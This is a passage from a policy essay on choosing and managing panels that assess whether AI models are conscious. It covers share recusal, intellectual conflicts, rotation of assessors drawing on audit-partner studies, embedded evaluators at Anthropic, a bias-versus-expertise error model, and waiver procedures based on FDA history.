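| Authorship of a study the panel is weighing | No limit | Explain the study, then leave while others judge it |
| Joint papers with its staff | Three years | Take a full part, with the tie on the register |
| Job at a rival | Current | Draft and vote, but not lead |

This version would leave six of the 14 authors to assess a Google model, before any check for undeclared ties. Seth would stay because the company he declared is not Google, although the organiser would want to know whether the two companies do business together. If the rules still left too few people, the organiser would have to choose between granting waivers and appointing less qualified assessors.

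### Shares after Anthropic's flotation

The table leaves out shares because their owner can usually get rid of them. Until recently that was difficult for anyone holding shares in Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that former employees of private AI companies can't easily sell at short notice. Anthropic's flotation that November created a public market for its shares, so an organiser can now reasonably ask a candidate to sell instead of standing aside. But companies that float commonly stop staff and early investors from selling for some months, so the organiser should ask when a candidate will be free to sell.

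For developers with publicly traded shares, this weakens the case for letting ordinary panel members keep their stakes. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that excludes from the evaluation anyone who holds direct equity in the company or has an immediate family member who does. That rule is better for a consciousness panel. An expert who can sell but prefers not to has chosen to keep the shares rather than serve. Someone who can't sell yet could give evidence without drafting or voting. Collier (2011), in an article on medical guidelines, likewise treats a writer's own stock as a strong conflict, probably worse than an unrestricted company grant to the writer's institution.

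Index funds are different because each company is usually a small part of the fund. The figures below are invented and assume that a panel's verdict moves the developer's share price by 2%.

| Holding worth $300,000 | Share invested in the developer | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own shares | 100% | $6,000 |
| A fund that holds mainly AI companies | 20% | $1,200 |
| A broad index fund | 1% | $60 |

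Nobody is likely to slant a report for $60, and excluding everyone with a pension in a broad fund would leave almost nobody on the panel for no benefit. The organiser could record broad funds without requiring their sale, but treat holdings in a specialised AI fund like direct shares once they exceed a set amount. Shares in another company that owns part of the developer need the same calculation. For example, a large holding in Google is a direct interest in Gemini and, because Google owns part of Anthropic, a diluted interest in Claude.

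The candidate has to complete any sale of shares before seeing confidential evidence. Trading in a listed company's shares based on an unpublished assessment could break insider-trading law, and a sale halfway through the assessment would look bad even if legal. The candidate should also agree not to buy the shares back during the year after the report, when the exit rule would bar them from taking a job at the company. The candidate can't sell options or shares they haven't yet received, so these should count as current holdings.

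Selling shares removes the financial interest but not any loyalty that came with it. An outside academic who bought a few shares when the company went public could sell them and join a panel the next day. A former employee would still have to complete the entry wait, which would start no earlier than the date of the sale.

### Commitment to a theory

Recusal over financial ties does not address commitment to a theory, which may be the larger source of bias. In the illustrative assessments by Chandaria and colleagues, the probability that current language models are conscious ran from below 1% to roughly 80%. The estimate depended as much on which level of description they weighted most as on how they read the evidence. They warn that the spread shows how sensitive the model is to assumptions and is not an established range. It is not the same kind of measure as the 15-point effect of sponsor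 ties on drug committee votes, but comparing the two gives no reason to think that money matters more.

The recusal rules for the antithrombotic guidelines were also meant to cover "intellectual conflicts", such as having written a study or held a grant that bore directly on a recommendation, and treated them as seriously as financial ones. *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important* (Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues, 2014) analysed 431 of the recommendations. For 63 of them (15%), at least one panel member had a serious intellectual conflict but no serious financial one, and so could have voted under a rule that covered only financial conflicts.

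That definition would not work for choosing a consciousness panel. Under the guidelines, an expert could be assigned to a chapter outside their own research, as three of the ten leading experts were. A panel asking whether one model is conscious has only one topic, so it could not reassign experts this way. Some experts also complained that the policy ignored the methodologists' commitment to their own grading system, and Neumann and co-workers acknowledge that three of the five researchers on the interview study shared that commitment. It is unclear how much such conflicts matter, and Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023) say in *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* that comparatively little is known about them.

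Recusal over money can leave a panel's mix of theories less balanced. A rule against stakes in any AI company would remove Anil Seth from a panel assessing a Google model, and the view that consciousness probably arises only in living things might lose its strongest advocate. The organiser should check the balance of views after recusals. If one side has lost its only member, the organiser could look for someone with similar views and no stake in an AI company, or ask the recused person for a written argument that the panel has to answer.

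Kalkar and colleagues offer a realistic standard of neutrality, which lets evaluators have values and opinions as long as these don't determine the findings in advance. A record should link each finding to the evidence and choices behind it. Members of a consciousness panel could write down how much weight they give each theory, and what evidence would change their minds, before they see any results from the AI system. The panel would publish these statements with its report. Chandaria and colleagues have put an interactive version of their model online. With a similar tool, a reader who distrusted one member's weights could replace them and see how much the probability changed.

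## Rotating assessors between developers

A panel member who has no ties when appointed can develop them through the work. After several assessments of one developer's models, the member knows its researchers, uses its tools and may have picked up its way of reading evidence. They may also want to be asked back. Rotation addresses both problems by moving assessors to another developer after a fixed time. However, the panel loses some knowledge of the first developer's models, and rotation requires more assessors in a field that may have only 20 to 60 people.

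### Familiarity and the hope of being asked back

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the independence rules for accountants applied to it. Rotation would do little about social ties, because someone who moves from assessing Anthropic to assessing OpenAI keeps the same friends, so those ties have to be handled by recusal. Rotation addresses a narrower kind of familiarity, which an assessor develops by spending years with one team and learning to see experiments as that team does.

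Assessors' wish to be asked back is a separate problem, and it can arise even when no money is involved. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who fears he will lose later evaluations unless his report is glowing. Bak-Coleman uses the example to criticize AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation, which he thinks cannot stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

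An assessor whose fixed term can't be renewed has no reason to be lenient in the hope of renewal. This works only if the developer can't end the term early, since otherwise the assessor might still be lenient to avoid dismissal. The developer should also have no say in where the assessor goes next, or a reputation for leniency could help the assessor get the next assignment.

### How many people rotation needs

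Suppose that five developers each have a panel with three seats, and that assessors serve for three years and then spend three years away from that developer. There are 15 seats. If people may not assess any developer during their time away, the number needed is:

people = seats × (years on + years off) ÷ years on = 15 × (3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 30

If assessors may move straight from one developer's panel to another's, 15 people are enough to fill the panels, because each takes a seat that someone else has just left.

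The table compares both versions with the estimated pool. It assumes that a third of qualified people have current ties to developers, as in the earlier invented example, and that the organiser excludes them all.

| Qualified pool | Left without current ties | If people rest between terms (30 needed) | If people move to another developer (15 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 17 short | 2 short |
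| 40 | 27 | 3 short | 12 to spare |
| 60 | 40 | 10 to spare | 25 to spare |

Resting assessors works only if the pool is near the top of the range. Even with 40 people, the ten spare assessors have to cover for everyone who is busy, unwilling or recused. A two-year entry wait covering all developers would cut the pool from 40 to 30, leaving nobody spare.

Longer terms reduce the number of assessors needed only if time off doesn't grow in proportion. Five years on and five off still takes 30 people. Seven years on and two off would take 20, but seven years is longer than Anthropic has existed.

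The organiser can further reduce the number of people needed who know both fields by deciding which seats require them. If each panel had one such person and filled its other two seats with specialists in one field or the other, the five panels would need ten people who knew both fields with resting, and five without. Even the smallest pool in the table could supply that many. The drawback is that the two specialists would have to rely heavily on one colleague.

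Replacing a whole panel at once would leave nobody who remembered the last assessment. The organiser can avoid this by appointing the first three members for one, two and three years, and every later member for three. Each panel then gains one newcomer a year and keeps two people who know the developer. Fifteen people are still enough for five panels if the five members who finish each year all move to the next developer on a fixed list.

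On that schedule, an assessor would return to a developer after 12 years away. With only two developers, the assessor would return after three years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* (2012) gives a reason to prefer the longer gap. It found that auditors who returned to a former client after a compulsory break tended to treat it more favourably. Returns were also more likely when the client had faced larger corrections to its accounts just before the break ended, which suggests that some companies wanted the more lenient auditor back.

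### What rotation has done in financial auditing

When a large audit firm checks a company's accounts, one partner leads the work and another reviews it. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the firm to replace both partners at least every five years (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*).

The most encouraging evidence for such a rule comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, counted audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A new partner may notice errors that the old one had stopped seeing, and the old partner knows that somebody else will soon go through the files. A consciousness panel would get the last-year effect without losing any expertise,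 as long as the successor reads the departing assessor's files.

American results are less favourable. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit-Partner Rotations and Tenure* covered 2,385 compulsory partner changes at clients of the six largest audit firms between 2008 and 2014. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports that audit quality was on average unrelated to how long the partner had served. However, companies announced more restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, in the first two years after a change. The new partners may have been catching their predecessors' mistakes.

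Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that reporting got worse after a change of partner. They had to infer when partners changed because American firms did not name them publicly. The larger study used the regulator's own data, so it is probably the better guide to the average effect. But Litt and colleagues also found that the difficulties appeared in the first year at the four biggest firms and lasted at least three years at other firms. Smaller offices also seemed to struggle more. If assessors from small charities took as long to adjust, a three-year term would end just as they had caught up.

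Rotation also takes extra time and money. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* found significantly higher fees and later audit reports immediately after a compulsory change of partner. Delay would be a bigger problem for a consciousness assessment than for a financial audit, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the report comes out.

### Changing the person or the organisation

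An audit firm still wants to keep its client after changing the partner in charge. European Union rules go further than American ones by requiring companies to invite bids from other audit firms after ten years. Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang doubt that changing the partner is a sufficient substitute for changing the firm, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). They found that the longer a firm had audited a company, the longer misstatements took to be discovered. According to Lennox, however, the US government's audit office concluded in 2003 that compulsory changes of firm might not be the most efficient remedy.

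Italian listed companies appointed audit firms for three-year terms and could renew them twice, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors were more conservative in the last three years, when they could not be reappointed, even though they should have been most familiar with the company by then. This suggests that the wish for reappointment did more harm than familiarity. If so, a single longer term would be better for a consciousness panel than a short term that the developer can renew.

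Rotating assessment organisations would be hard in AI consciousness because so few exist. With one organisation per developer and the same three-year terms, five developers would need five organisations if the organisations swapped developers after each term, or ten if each sat out a term between assignments. Eleos is the only organisation with a public record of repeated assessments of a developer's models. For now, rotation in this field mostly has to mean rotating between individual assessors, including colleagues at the same organisation.

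Some audit firms are too small to rotate partners, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission exempts firms that have fewer than five audit clients with publicly traded securities and fewer than ten partners. The exemption requires that at least once every three years, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, review each audit that would otherwise break the rotation rule.

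A charity the size of Eleos would probably fall within limits like these, and the same arrangement would suit it. It could keep its experienced assessors on Claude if an outsider regularly examined their work. The outsider could read the interview transcripts, check the wording of the questions and ask whether the assessors had interpreted similar behaviour consistently across models. This inspection would be weaker than a review of accounts because nobody could confirm that the verdict was right. It should also happen more often than every three years, and every second assessment would be reasonable.

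The field has no inspector to do this. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors" for AI safety and security, modelled on the American board. Until a similar body exists for welfare assessments, the panel's organiser could hire one specialist who had no part in the earlier work.

### What Eleos gained by assessing Claude twice

Eleos interviewed Claude 4 in spring 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as part of its assessments, so it could report how Claude had changed. According to *Eleos AI Research*, Mythos Preview was significantly less suggestible on welfare topics than Opus 4, one of the Claude 4 models, so an interviewer could less easily lead it towards a particular answer. It also showed an equanimity about the uncertain aspects of its nature that Opus 4 had lacked. Anthropic's internal work also found reduced suggestibility, but Mythos Preview's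 choices in Anthropic's own test still shifted markedly when the question came from the welfare team.

A new team would have had trouble making this comparison. How suggestible a model seems depends on how hard the interviewer pushes, so a team using its own questions couldn't tell whether the model had changed or only the interviewing had. Eleos could solve much of the problem by handing over its questions, transcripts and scoring rules, but an experienced interviewer's sense of when an answer is worth pursuing would be harder to pass on.

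Keeping the same assessor also preserves its mistakes. If Eleos had misread the older model's hedging in 2025, the same misreading could distort the comparison a year later. Repeating the questions can also mislead, because a developer may train a later model on published discussion of the earlier interviews, and the model might give steadier answers for that reason.

The best time to change assessors is therefore during an assessment rather than between assessments. The old and new teams could each score the same transcripts without seeing the other's scores, then interview the new model separately, using some old questions and some new ones. If their scores agreed, the new team could continue the comparison with some confidence. If the scores differed, readers would learn how much the earlier results had depended on who did the scoring. The panel would have to pay two teams for one assessment,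 but only once every few years.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Safety evaluators have already worked more closely inside a developer than welfare assessors have. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

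*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under looser terms than the previous ones. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

EconoTimes' account of the new terms mentions no limit on how long the same six people may stay, and SE Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as pledging "ongoing" access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the developer they assess, but that condition does not address familiarity. A limit could still follow, since EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to back evaluators who work inside developers by 15 December 2026, and plans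 to cover independence among other subjects.

METR is large enough to rotate people internally. Its website lists 25 technical staff, and keeping a team of six in place, with each person serving for three years and then resting for three, would take 12 of them. A second team of the same size at another developer would bring the total to 24, almost the entire list, unless people could move directly between the two teams. A second team is plausible because OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

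Confidentiality makes it harder to defend either rotating assessors or keeping the same ones. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check how METR interpreted this evidence, so a second team with the same access would be valuable. But a successor who had only the public report would start with very little. A rotation rule should therefore require the developer to show incoming assessors everything the outgoing ones saw.

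Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. This would make a handover easier, because a new team could start from the same list of claims. Parts of a welfare assessment would fit this format, such as testing whether a model's stated preferences predict its choices, but the question of whether the model is conscious would not, because there is no agreement on what would settle it.

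Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. It would be unlikely to want an assessor who knew that information to go straight on to assess a rival. A consciousness panel could reduce the problem by having most members work from interviews and behavioural tests, and giving only one or two access to model internals. Those members could take a year off before moving to the next developer, by which time much of what they knew would be out of date. If the members in all 15 seats had to take that year off, the panels would need 20 people, which a pool of 40 could supply with seven to spare.

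## Choosing between experts with ties and less qualified assessors

Cooling-off periods, recusal and rotation all shrink the pool of assessors and sometimes leave a panel with an empty seat. The organiser can fill it with an expert who has ties to the developer or with someone who has no ties but knows less. The expert may favour the developer, while the less qualified person may misread the evidence. Leaving the seat empty avoids both risks but means fewer people to catch mistakes.

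### Weighing bias against lack of skill

Statisticians have a standard way of adding up errors like these. Suppose that each of n panel members states a probability that a model is conscious, and the panel reports the average. The panel's mean squared error is:

b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

An error here is the gap between the panel's figure and the probability that a fully informed person with no stake would reach from the same evidence. Squaring the gap makes large errors count for more and stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. The score is the mean of these squared errors over many assessments, and lower is better.

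In this formula, b is the shared bias, or how far people of this kind consistently lean in the same direction. The individual spread, s, is how far a typical member strays from where that bias alone would put them. The correlation between members' errors is r. If r is 0, one member's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error.

The second half of the formula comes from averaging the members' errors. The square of the sum of n members' errors has n terms for individual members, which average s² each, and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of members, which average rs² each. Dividing the total by n² gives the expression above.

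Take some invented numbers. Experts with ties lean 8 percentage points towards the verdict the developer wants (b = 0.08), and each strays by about 10 points (s = 0.10). Novices, meaning people who have no ties but know the field less well, have no shared bias but stray by 20 points. With five members whose errors are independent, the scores are:

Experts: 0.08² + 0.10² ÷ 5 = 0.0064 + 0.0020 = 0.0084

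Novices: 0² + 0.20² ÷ 5 = 0.0080

The novices do slightly better. But if r is 0.5, the novices' score is almost twice as bad, at 0.0240 compared with 0.0124 for the experts. The table gives the scores for other panel sizes.

| Panel size | Experts, independent errors | Novices, independent errors | Experts, r = 0.5 | Novices, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0164 | 0.0400 | 0.0164 | 0.0400 |
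| 3 | 0.0097 | 0.0133 | 0.0131 | 0.0267 |
| 5 | 0.0084 | 0.0080 | 0.0124 | 0.0240 |
| 10 | 0.0074 | 0.0040 | 0.0119 | 0.0220 |
| Very large | 0.0064 | Close to 0 | 0.0114 | 0.0200 |

Adding members reduces independent errors but not shared bias. The score of experts with these ties therefore can't fall below 0.0064, the square of their bias, however many join. Novices with independent errors overtake them at five members and keep improving as more join. If the correlation between novices' errors (r) is 0.5, the experts do better at every panel size, because added novices mostly repeat the others' mistakes. In the five-person example, a correlation of only 0.02 is enough to put the experts ahead.

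Novices' errors would probably be much more correlated than that, since people new to a subject tend to learn it from the same few sources. If all five learned how a model works from its developer's system card, they would all miss whatever the card left out. They would probably also favor the developer, so their bias would no longer be zero even though none of them had taken its money. Experts who move in the same circles can share mistakes too, but they have some independent knowledge they can use to question a system card.

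The 8-point bias is a guess, and which panel is more accurate depends on it. With five members, the experts are more accurate if their bias is below 7.7 points when errors are independent, or below 13.4 points when r is 0.5. No organiser can tell whether a panel's bias is below these thresholds, because its average over many assessments is the right answer plus its bias, and separating the two requires knowing the right answer.

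Disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal b, because the expected variance of the members' figures around their own average is s²(1 − r). Correlated errors also make a panel look more reliable. With r at 0.5, the experts in the example would appear to differ by about 7 points instead of 10, because half of the variance in their errors is shared.

The formula is still useful for comparing ways to fill one seat. Suppose a panel already has four experts without ties, who have no shared bias and the same 10-point spread.

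| Fifth seat | Independent errors | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 0.0025 | 0.0063 |
| Expert with a tie | 0.0023 | 0.0063 |
| Novice | 0.0032 | 0.0088 |

Adding the expert with a tie to the four-member panel makes almost no difference, and adding a novice whose figure counts equally makes the panel worse. An organiser should therefore not grant a waiver just to fill a fifth seat. A waiver is worthwhile only if the expert knows something the other four don't. The formula leaves this out because it treats all experts as interchangeable.

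When experts without ties are scarcer, a mixed panel can be the best one available. Two experts with ties and three novices have an average bias of 3.2 points. If everyone's errors are independent, this panel scores 0.0066, better than five experts with ties or five novices. If every pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, it scores 0.0166, worse than the five experts but much better than the five novices. If errors have that correlation within each group but none between groups, the mixed panel scores 0.0118, again better than both.

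### A search for advisers without conflicts

How often an organiser faces this choice depends on how many experts without ties a proper search would find. Regulators and industry often want the same people, which *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) calls the "shared pool" dilemma. The FDA hired the consultancy Eastern Research Group to find out whether its drug and device committees could avoid this dilemma.

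*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) covers 16 meetings held between December 2005 and October 2006. Of the 124 standing committee members in the sample, 32 had waivers allowing them to take part despite a financial conflict. The consultants scored everyone on years of experience, years of clinical work, number of publications and h-index, which is the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each. They rescaled each measure from 0 for the lowest value in the sample to 1 for the highest, then averaged the four.

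Members with waivers had an average expertise score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for those without. About 260 extra publications would raise someone's score by the same 0.09. Expertise had no clear relationship to the size of a member's financial interest, which had a median of $14,500.

The gap doesn't show that experts with conflicts are generally better. The FDA granted 85% of these waivers because it judged that its need for the person outweighed the possible conflict. An adviser with a conflict and a modest record was less likely to get one, so the comparison favours waiver holders. The score also measures how long and productive a career has been rather than knowledge of the particular drug, a limitation that Ackerley and colleagues acknowledge.

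Their second exercise is more useful to a panel's organiser. They took the four meetings with the most waivers and looked for people who could replace the 17 members who held waivers. Using publication databases and university websites, they investigated about 212 people and chose 70, at least three for each member. This took about 88 hours. On a version of the score without clinical experience, the 70 candidates averaged 0.54 and the waiver holders averaged 0.39.

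FDA staff then searched the candidates' publications for declared conflicts. They also searched the publications of the 17 members, whose conflicts the agency already knew about, which let them check the method.

| Result of the search | 17 members with waivers | 70 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Declared a financial conflict | 11 | 32 |
| Had indirect support, such as a company grant | 2 | 5 |
| Stated that they had no conflict | 3 | 30 |
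| No information | 1 | 3 |

If their statements were accurate, the 30 candidates who reported no conflict could fill the 17 seats in every field except pharmacology. But three of the 17 members had published the same statement and still needed waivers. The search found a direct financial conflict for only 11 of the 17. If it missed the same share among the 70 candidates, about 49 had conflicts and 21 did not, which is still more than the 17 needed. However, the consultants hadn't asked any of the candidates whether they were willing to serve.

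Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the prospect of a panel without conflicts of interest was "speculative", and warned that the extra screening could delay public health decisions. In *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts*, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It calculated that one official could have replaced a committee's conflicted members in a week, with nearly two candidates for every seat.

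The consumer group has the better argument about how much work a search takes. The 88 hours come to about five per seat, although formal financial checks and recruitment would add to that. But the group is too confident about the supply of candidates, because there are "nearly two" per seat only if all 30 statements are accurate. The supply also varied between specialties. Clinical neurology had ten candidates without declared conflicts for five seats, while pharmacology had one for two.

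A consciousness panel's shortages will probably be similarly uneven. It may find plenty of philosophers without ties to developers, but nobody without ties who has recently worked on the internals of a leading model. It also has far fewer candidates to choose from. The consultants could exclude two thirds of 212 people and still have 70 left, which is more than the highest estimate of how many people know both consciousness science and language models.

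### What happened after the rules tightened

A law that took effect in October 2007 made the FDA's conflict-of-interest waivers harder to get. According to the FDA, the law bars committee members from a meeting if they or their immediate family have a financial interest that the outcome could affect. The agency can grant a waiver only if the person's expertise is essential to the committee, and the law limits how many waivers it can issue each year.

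By 2011 the agency's officials were saying publicly that experienced experts without conflicts were hard to find. In a letter to the agency, the watchdog group POGO (2011) called such statements misleading. It cited, among other evidence, a list of nearly 100 medical experts with no corporate ties that two journalists had published in the British Medical Journal in 2008.

The list shows that such people exist, but the FDA needs a lot of them. Ackerley and colleagues counted 48 advisory bodies averaging ten standing members each, or about 480 seats. The people on the list would have filled about a fifth of those seats, even if they had all agreed to serve and had known the right subjects. Cooper and Golec found that the committees' average expertise fell sharply after the rules tightened, which also suggests that the agency had trouble replacing people.

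Some of that trouble may have come from how the agency recruited. Officials told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that word of mouth was their most effective method, although it could produce only a limited number of nominations. Experts usually recommend people they know, so in a field with many industry ties, many of the people they recommend will have ties too. An organiser who asks only a few colleagues for names has little basis for declaring a shortage, because the search mostly covers people those colleagues know.

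### When every judge has a conflict

Courts have faced an extreme version of this problem for centuries. Judges normally step aside from cases in which they have an interest. *The 'Rule of Necessity'* (2019), an article for lawyers, quotes a court's summary of the exception, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Under this rule, judges with an interest may hear a case if nobody else can.

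The leading American example is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). In four consecutive years, Congress had stopped or reduced pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges. Thirteen judges sued, arguing that the Constitution forbids cutting a judge's pay. A federal statute requires judges to withdraw from any case in which they have a financial interest, but every federal judge, including all nine justices, had one in this case.

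The Court held that the statute didn't remove the old rule, which it traced to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case to which he was a party. Congress had assumed that whenever one judge withdrew, another could take over. If none could, withdrawal would deny people a hearing and defeat the statute's purpose of giving them a fair one. The Court then ruled for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two.

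The rule applies only after a search for substitutes has failed. The Court found that neither assigning another trial judge nor sending the appeal to a lower court would produce a judge without an interest. The trial court had also reduced the conflict by giving the first lawsuit to a newly appointed judge who was not among those claiming back pay. Similarly, when equally qualified candidates all have ties, a consciousness panel can choose the one whose tie is weakest.

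But the rule justifies less for a panel than for a court. Conflicts in AI rarely rule out every expert, because someone with a tie to one developer can often assess another's models. A court also has to decide the case in front of it, while a panel can postpone its report or publish one without a verdict. Postponing may leave the developer's own account as the only one available, but nobody loses a legal right to a hearing.

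Consent is another difference. In *Will*, the government agreed that the judges could sit even though they stood to win money from the government. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* records that the government relied on the rule again in a later case against a group of judges. The government was the party most exposed to the judges' bias and was willing to accept that bias. If a panel wrongly dismisses a model's capacity to suffer, the model is the most exposed, and it can't give consent that anyone could rely on.

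### The exception in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already contains an exception for a shortage of experts, though it covers large-scale risks from advanced models, not consciousness. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, developers may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

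An appendix to the code requires developers who sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, or if it can't appoint an appropriately qualified evaluator.

A waiver admits an assessor with a tie, while the second exemption lets the assessment go ahead without an independent outsider. This keeps a compromised evaluator from lending the result false credibility, but it leaves only the developer's internal evaluation, whose staff have the strongest tie. For consciousness assessments, an outside expert with a declared and limited tie would usually be better than no outsider.

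Any exemption of this kind also gives a developer a reason not to find anyone. The developer could describe the job so narrowly that only its own former staff qualify, or offer terms that no independent expert would accept. A panel's organiser should therefore run the search and judge the candidates without the developer's involvement. Outsiders could at least count the exemptions under the EU code. The chairs who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

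### A waiver procedure

A waiver should start with a public search. The organiser would publish a notice describing the knowledge the panel lacks, leave it open for four weeks and write directly to everyone on the register who might have that knowledge. It should also ask each of them to name people they have never worked with, which partly corrects for the limits of word of mouth. The organiser would record how many people the search reached, how many were qualified, how many had ties and how many declined. If most declined because of the pay or the timetable, the panel could fix that without a waiver.

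The organiser would then write down the reason for the waiver. They should name the question the panel can't answer, and explain why this person can answer it and why a smaller panel, a short delay or two specialists working together wouldn't be enough. "A leading expert in the field" is too vague, because it would justify admitting the same famous people every time. Someone outside the panel should approve the waiver, since the members may just want a colleague they like.

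An expert with ties should have the smallest role that still gives the panel the knowledge it lacks. Before 2007 the FDA issued both full waivers and limited ones, which let members join the discussion but not vote. A consciousness panel should normally use limited waivers, since experts can share their technical knowledge without voting. It might grant a voting waiver if recusals left only two or three members, but members without ties should always hold a majority and lead the panel.

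Some ties should never qualify for a voting waiver. Before 2007, one of the laws governing the FDA's waivers prohibited them when a member's own scientific work was involved. The panel's rules against members voting on their own model or study should likewise never be waived, even when few others have their expertise.

The panel should publish the tie before it starts work. At FDA meetings, an official read out the names of members with waivers and the type of waiver each had received. A consciousness panel could put the same details on its website, with the dates and amount band from the register, and repeat them next to the person's name in the report. Readers would then learn of the tie from the panel rather than from a later news story.

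Every waiver should also expire when the panel publishes its report or after six months, whichever comes first, and it should end immediately if the tie becomes stronger. Renewal should require a new search, because someone who was unavailable before may now be free, or a former employee of the developer may have completed a cooling-off period.

The record for an invented case might look like this:

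| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | How to tell whether removing part of a model's internal workings had a specific effect or just damaged its writing |
| Search | Open for four weeks; 31 people contacted, 9 qualified, 6 of them with ties to the developer, 3 without ties who declined |
| Person and tie | Researcher who left the developer eight months ago; holds no shares |
| Why this person | Has the weakest tie of the four qualified people who were willing to serve |
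| Alternatives considered | A four-month delay would complete the cooling-off period, but the developer plans to replace the model in two |
| Role | Answers written questions and explains the experiment; no drafting or vote |
| Expiry | Publication of the report, or 30 June if earlier |

This record would let critics make specific objections. For example, a researcher with the same knowledge and no tie could write in and say so. The organiser should publish the record at least two weeks before the person sees any confidential evidence, so that an objection can still change the decision.

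### How waivers become routine

Granting a waiver to an expert with ties can make the next waiver easier to justify. The expert gains experience that no other outsider has, and may be the only candidate who qualifies if the next notice requires "experience of assessing this developer's models". If later notices keep that requirement, experts without ties never get the experience, and after a few rounds the search has little chance of finding anyone else.

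Developers can also create the shortage that waivers are meant to solve. If a company hires, funds or advises most of the specialists in a subject, an organiser can truthfully report that no one without a tie was available. A panel that allowed a waiver whenever every available specialist had one would therefore be least strict about the developers with the most influence over the field.

Exceptions can become common, as they did at the FDA before the 2007 law. At least one member had a financial conflict at 73% of the drug committee meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, but only 1% of members stood aside. In Ackerley and colleagues' sample, 45 of the 211 participants (21%) had at least one waiver. That overstates the agency-wide share, because the sample included only meetings with at least one waiver for a standing member. A quarter of the standing members with waivers had more than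 one.

A panel, or several panels working together, could publish a few figures each year so that outsiders would notice the same drift.

| Figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of panel members serving under a waiver | It rises two years in a row |
| Share of waiver requests approved | Almost all of them |
| Waivers per person | The same person receives a third |
| Qualified people contacted for each waiver | The number falls while the field grows |
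| Reasons given | The wording repeats from one waiver to the next |
| Waivers by developer | One developer accounts for most of them |

None of these figures proves that a waiver was wrong. A high approval rate may mean that organisers ask only when they have a strong case. The numbers will also be small. Four assessments a year with five members each would make 20 places, so a rise from three waivers to five could easily be chance. Publishing three-year totals next to the annual figures would help, and so would publishing every record, because readers can judge five written reasons more easily than a percentage.

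A fixed limit on waivers is harder to explain away than a warning sign. The FDA's limit is annual, so a weak request in January can use up a waiver needed for a strong one in November. A limit for each panel avoids this. One voting waiver on a panel of five would be reasonable, because a member with the 8-point bias in the earlier example would move the average by only 1.6 points, not counting any influence on the other members.

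If a panel reaches its limit and still lacks the knowledge to judge part of the evidence, it should leave that part undecided and say what expertise was missing. Kalkar and colleagues want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to count as a valid result, so that a company can't gain by withholding information. The same rule would stop a developer from gaining by hiring everyone who could check its work.

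## Widening the pool and changing how assessors are chosen and paid

Panels run short of qualified people partly because organisers want every member to know both consciousness science and language models. Whether specialists in only one of these fields can do the job instead depends on the task. The tasks include choosing indicators, running technical tests, interpreting the results and checking the reasoning.

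### Which tasks need both kinds of expertise

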